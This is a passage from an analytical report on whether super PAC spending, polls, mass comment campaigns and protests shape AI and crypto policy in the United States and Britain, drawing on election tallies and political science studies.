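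The clearest figures are for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. After the November election, its spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted 92 races and separated those in which Fairshake's candidate was already the favorite from those that were competitive. For general elections, her tracker counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning toward one party.

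| Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 of 92 | 91% |
| All, if Fairshake had won half of the competitive races | 83 of 92 | 90% |
| All, if it had lost every competitive race | 74 of 92 | 80% |

A network with no effect on any election could expect roughly the result in the fourth row, which is only one win below the real one. Losing every competitive race would still have left a win rate of 80%. The record is much worse measured in dollars, because about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost.

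Sherrod Brown's last two Senate races show how unreliable claims of credit can be. When Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". He won in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning.

A super PAC may have good reasons to spend on candidates who will win anyway. Legislators are more likely to take a call from someone who has given them money, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*. White thinks crypto groups also use such spending to reward loyalty and inflate their win rates. If the money buys access, it could influence a bill without changing any election result, and win rates wouldn't measure that influence either.

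The advertisements may also avoid AI regulation. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), mentioned technology only as something Texas should invest in to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but voters learned nothing from the ad about his views on AI regulation, so his win is not evidence of what they think about it.

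### Whether fear changed any bills

Leading the Future may not have needed to win Bores's race to influence policy. Kovacevich says such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Anyone who pushed for AI rules without consulting the industry would know that an $8 million campaign could follow. Public First was signalling that it would defend them.

The AI super PACs follow the model of Fairshake, which in 2024 spent heavily against the crypto industry's opponents and for its allies in both parties. A major bill on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money, then became law. This looks like the strongest precedent for the view that money decides policy, but President Trump also supported the industry, and in Baumgartner and colleagues' data an administration's support mattered more than a financial advantage.

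If a legislator drops a clause to avoid becoming a target, no campaign filing will record it. A lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about a similar case, in which a close ally in Congress had voted the lobbyist's way on a bill but would not "lead this fight" because he wanted to raise money from business, especially the high-tech industry. A study of votes would have counted him as an ally.

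The RAISE Act is a rough test, and the order of events is consistent with Leading the Future's threat having worked. New York's legislature passed the strict version two months before the network existed, and Governor Hochul negotiated the weaker one a month after the network announced that it would campaign against Bores. According to CNBC, Leading the Future then supported the final law while still campaigning against him.

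But other explanations fit at least as well. Hochul was also under direct industry pressure and had California's law to copy, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 without any AI super PAC to fear. Any extra effect of a super PAC would therefore be hard to detect.

There is also some evidence that the threat failed. After Leading the Future launched, members of both parties in Congress proposed stricter duties for AI developers than they had proposed before. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against AI super PAC money instead, and won his state Senate race on the day Bores lost. But one candidate's win is weak evidence, and proposing a bill carries less political risk than forcing a vote on it. This evidence also misses any bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce.

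Advocates of regulation saw the New York race as the end of the threat from Leading the Future. Calvin told Politico that the group had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left as one that politicians "don't seem particularly afraid of". Carson called the loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, because donors had shown they would match the industry's money. He also says pressure from his super PACs led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed".

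Both camps benefit when legislators believe their threats and promises of protection, so their behavior is more informative than their statements. Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future finished the year's elections with just over $20 million in the bank, more than twice what it spent against Bores.

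A researcher could test whether fear of the super PACs affects legislation by comparing AI bills from before and after the groups appeared in August 2025. If legislators in competitive seats cut more from their bills than colleagues in safe seats, and only after that date, that would be much better evidence of such an effect than any election result.

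## Do polls, petitions and mass letters decide?

If the AI super PACs' money changed few election results in 2026, public support might matter more. People who think so often use "grassroots" for three different kinds of support. The first is opinion measured by polls, whose respondents may never have thought about the subject before. The second is mass messages, such as petitions, form letters and scripted calls, which take each sender a minute or two. The third is the work of a few residents who attend hearing after hearing, read the drafts and remember how each official voted.

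Supporters of SB 1047 had a favorable poll and thousands of calls and signatures, but Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill. Residents who kept coming to zoning hearings have often held up data centers, although it is easier to persuade officials to refuse a project than to sign a bill.

### Support without urgency

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 asked developers to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. About 60% of people polled supported the idea, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on international cooperation. No leading developer paused.

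Governments did take up AI safety soon afterwards. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results that October, the UK held a summit at Bletchley Park, and both countries set up AI safety institutes. The letter may have helped put the subject on their agenda, but so did ChatGPT. None of these measures imposed a pause. The researchers caution that greater public concern doesn't necessarily change policy.

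One reason is that people can favor a policy without caring much about it. Blue Rose Research (2026), a US polling firm, found in January that Americans ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. In the same survey, 39% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 18% were optimistic. An official who goes against public opinion on an issue ranked that low probably loses few votes. NBC's exit poll that November suggests AI had become more important to voters, though the question also covered data centers.

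Voters also find it easier to punish officials when the parties take opposite sides. AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue, even though people widely expect it to transform the labor market. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why.

### Does Congress follow the public on AI?

Polls record people's answers to questions. Daniel Schiff, who also worked on the email experiment with state legislators, studied what people brought up themselves. His article *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) compares 4.9 million tweets that used the AI hashtag between 2017 and 2019 with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 articles in The New York Times.

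Schiff used keyword lists to identify three ways of framing AI. The innovation frame is about economic growth, the ethics frame is about issues such as bias and rights, and the competition frame is about rivalry with other countries, mainly China. He then counted each group's weekly messages and tested whether a rise in one group's count went with a rise in another's.

His simpler test compared counts within the same week, using a model that allows for trends in each series. The table shows how Congress's tweets changed when the public's weekly total rose by one standard deviation, roughly the size of an ordinary fluctuation. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if none existed.

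| Frame | Congress's average tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

A similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with an increase of only 2.4% in the public's. Schiff reads this as a sign that the public leads, but a comparison within one week can't really show who moved first. The link was about equally significant in both directions, and a single news story could have prompted both groups to tweet. The public's percentage may be smaller because its 31,000 tweets a week fluctuate less, relative to their number, than Congress's six or seven.

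His other test is better evidence because it predicts each group's tweets from what all three groups published in the previous two weeks. The public's earlier tweets accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress's earlier tweets had no comparable effect on the public. As in the first test, the public seemed to lead only on AI in general and on innovation.

This result runs against the expectation that ethical concern about AI comes from the public. The share of Congress's AI tweets that dealt with ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress therefore probably picked up the subject elsewhere, perhaps from advocacy groups and researchers. But the test could easily have missed a real effect, because Congress sent only about two tweets a week on AI ethics.

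People who tweet with an AI hashtag are also not a cross-section of voters, and Schiff's data end three years before ChatGPT. Most importantly, he measured attention, in this case one or two extra tweets a week from 535 members of Congress, rather than legislation.

Studies of other subjects disagree about how much the general public leads. Schiff notes that *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019), which covered 100 policy topics, did not find that the general public led Congress, though more attentive groups, including each party's own supporters, had a modest influence.

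State legislators seem to listen to the public more, which matters for AI because states have passed most of the US laws on it. *Bottom Up?* (2026), by Andreu Casas and colleagues, used machine learning to sort more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 by topic. It found that state legislators consistently took up the issues that members of Congress were discussing, but also responded strongly to the public in their own states. Regional news media had a moderate influence. Presidents and national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had little influence, according to *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, the researchers' center at New York University.

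Legislators responded most to partisans who follow state politics closely. These constituents resemble the residents who keep coming to hearings more than the people who answer a poll. The study measured attention, so a legislator who took up an issue and then voted against what constituents wanted would still count as responsive.

### Who sends the mass letters

US federal agencies usually have to publish a draft of a new rule and accept comments from anyone before making it final. Most drafts get few comments, but some get hundreds of thousands. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord gathered about 58 million comments on rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2020. He looked for ten-word phrases that appeared in at least 100 comments on a rule but not in the rule itself. These phrases nearly always came from form letters, which he could trace to the organizations that supplied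 them.

*Public Pressure* reports that just 100 organizations mobilized over 80% of the comments. Most were public interest groups that lobby in the same coalitions. Their letters overwhelmingly supported rules proposed under President Obama and opposed those proposed under President Trump, because the largest of these groups are closer to the Democrats.

This makes it hard to separate grassroots pressure from professional advocacy. The people who sign form letters may care deeply about the subject, but an organization's staff chose which rule to comment on, wrote the text and decided when to send the emails. Its lawyers often submit a technical comment too. On a 2015 rule about which waters federal law protects, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, submitted 69 pages of detailed argument on behalf of several organizations, and its coalition of 15 groups mobilized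 about 944,000 comments. Judge-Lord treats the letters and the legal argument as parts of one lobbying effort, which seems right. The number of letters therefore reflects an organization's mailing list as well as the strength of public feeling.

Companies sometimes pay for a campaign and make it look like spontaneous public support, a practice known as astroturfing. Judge-Lord found that such campaigns were rare and almost always came in response to a large public interest campaign. Businesses that can send lawyers and lobbyists have less need for mass campaigns. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, used a mass campaign on 0.3% of the rules it lobbied on, compared with 5% for the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large non-profit.

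These figures may understate astroturfing today. Judge-Lord's method depends on copied text, and a company can now use a language model to word every letter differently.

### Do bigger campaigns win more?

Judge-Lord compared a random sample of 31 rules that had attracted a mass campaign with 45 rules on which the same organizations had commented without one. His research assistants checked the draft and final versions of each rule against what each coalition had asked for. They scored the result from −2 (the rule moved the opposite way) to 2 (the coalition got most of what it wanted).

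*Policy Influence* reports little evidence that mass campaigns helped. The 944,000 comments on the water rule came with a score of 1. A coalition of three environmental groups also scored 1 on an air pollution rule a few years earlier, without any mass letters. Payday lenders mobilized more than a million comments against a rule on their industry and weakened it somewhat, but did not stop it.

Public interest coalitions that ran mass campaigns scored about one point lower than those that did not, after Judge-Lord adjusted for factors such as the coalition's size and the agency. The letters are unlikely to have caused this gap, much of which came from campaigns against rules proposed under Trump. Public interest groups also use campaigns to find members and donors for later fights, so they have reason to run them even when they expect to lose. Businesses have little reason to pay for a campaign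 unless they think it will work, which would make their campaigns look more effective than they are.

The sample doesn't rule out a modest benefit either. Only 46 of its coalitions ran mass campaigns, and 11 of those represented private interests. Agencies may also have written their drafts with a campaign in mind, and the scores would not measure any influence at that stage.

Agencies are hard to sway with mass letters because the law requires them to decide on facts and legal arguments, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has told campaigners. Legislators need votes and can act on numbers alone. Judge-Lord tested whether campaigns work indirectly, by getting members of Congress to press the agency. Legislators tended to write about the same rules that drew mass comments, but the evidence that campaigns brought in allies or deterred opponents was weak.

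Supporting the agency's draft was more reliably linked to success, and was worth about 1.5 points. Coalitions with more organizations also did better, but this link disappeared when Judge-Lord compared the same organization's results across different rules. In California, Cohen and colleagues found that the link between varied support letters and success in committee was strongest on bills that established organizations lobbied on little or not at all. A legislator may therefore learn more from ten letters from ten different kinds of organization than from ten thousand copies of one letter.

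### Protests for a pause in AI development

Protests about the dangers of advanced AI are growing, but they remain small. A London protest in February 2026 peaked at about 300 people, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug, which put the day's total at 500. In San Francisco that September, about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference, according to Torrez (2026), *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. On November 21, around 1,000 people marched to Downing Street to demand a pause and international regulation, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

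Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these protests changed a law or an official's position. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them with the protests against genetically modified food. It notes the lack of research and argues that the protesters' main handicap was a shortage of political allies. The same gap in research exists for petitions and letter drives about AI, and for any industry campaigns on AI that posed as spontaneous. All of these may still have some effect. The British government has not agreed to a pause, but a protest could change what a minister says or which bill a legislator sponsors.

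*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard to measure the event's effect on opinion. The median estimate of the probability that AI, if developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. But people who attend such a talk are unusually interested in the subject, and half of this audience already put the risk at 50% or more beforehand.

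A randomized trial suggests that warning of human extinction, the message PauseAI is best known for, may be a poor way to recruit people. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post. However, the trial measured only what people said they were willing to do, and a few highly committed people may matter more to a protest group than many mildly willing ones.

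Campaigners also worry that disruptive protest could turn the public against them. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports that support for climate policies did not fall in polls taken around climate protests in Britain. The share of people willing to join some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but the researchers were unsure how to interpret the rise.

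### Opinion as a limit on lobbyists

Public opinion could matter a great deal without deciding any single vote, if it determines what lobbyists can ask for and what officials dare to give them. Judge-Lord describes the US "Do Not Call" rule against unwanted sales calls. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission expected the telemarketing industry's allies in Congress to kill it. Then thousands of annoyed people, encouraged by consumer groups, sent supportive comments. Officials told him the comments "scared off" the legislators the industry was relying on, and the next year Congress wrote the agency's authority into law.

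But members of Congress forced the same agency to back down on rules for undertakers and used-car dealers after discovering how many of these businesses were in their districts and how well connected the owners were. The public presumably disliked being cheated over a funeral or a car too, but the businesses were better organized.

Broader evidence also supports the view that public opinion limits policy. In a 2003 review by the sociologist Paul Burstein, cited in the post on climate protests, public opinion mattered in about 75% of the policy changes studied. That figure is probably too high for policy as a whole, because researchers tend to study issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters ask about issues people care about.

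Some of what happened in AI policy is what one would expect if politicians and companies thought that openly opposing all AI rules had become risky. Newsom signed a weaker safety bill a year after vetoing a stronger one, and Senator Cruz came to accept duties for AI companies. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, paid for an advertisement that avoided the subject. Each of these has other possible explanations.

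Even so, the limits leave lobbyists plenty of room. Polls suggest most voters want AI safety laws, but few voters could say whether a law should require outside audits or how many hours a company should have to report an accident. Companies won many of their concessions on SB 1047 and SB 53 on these points. Public opinion may have made it hard for Newsom to sign no AI safety bill, but it gave him little reason to prefer the stronger one.

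Data centers come closest to a test of public opinion's influence, because opinion on them changed so quickly. As the public turned against them, state legislators proposed far fewer new incentives for them. But organized opposition was growing at the same time, so the drop can't show what effect public opinion would have had on its own.
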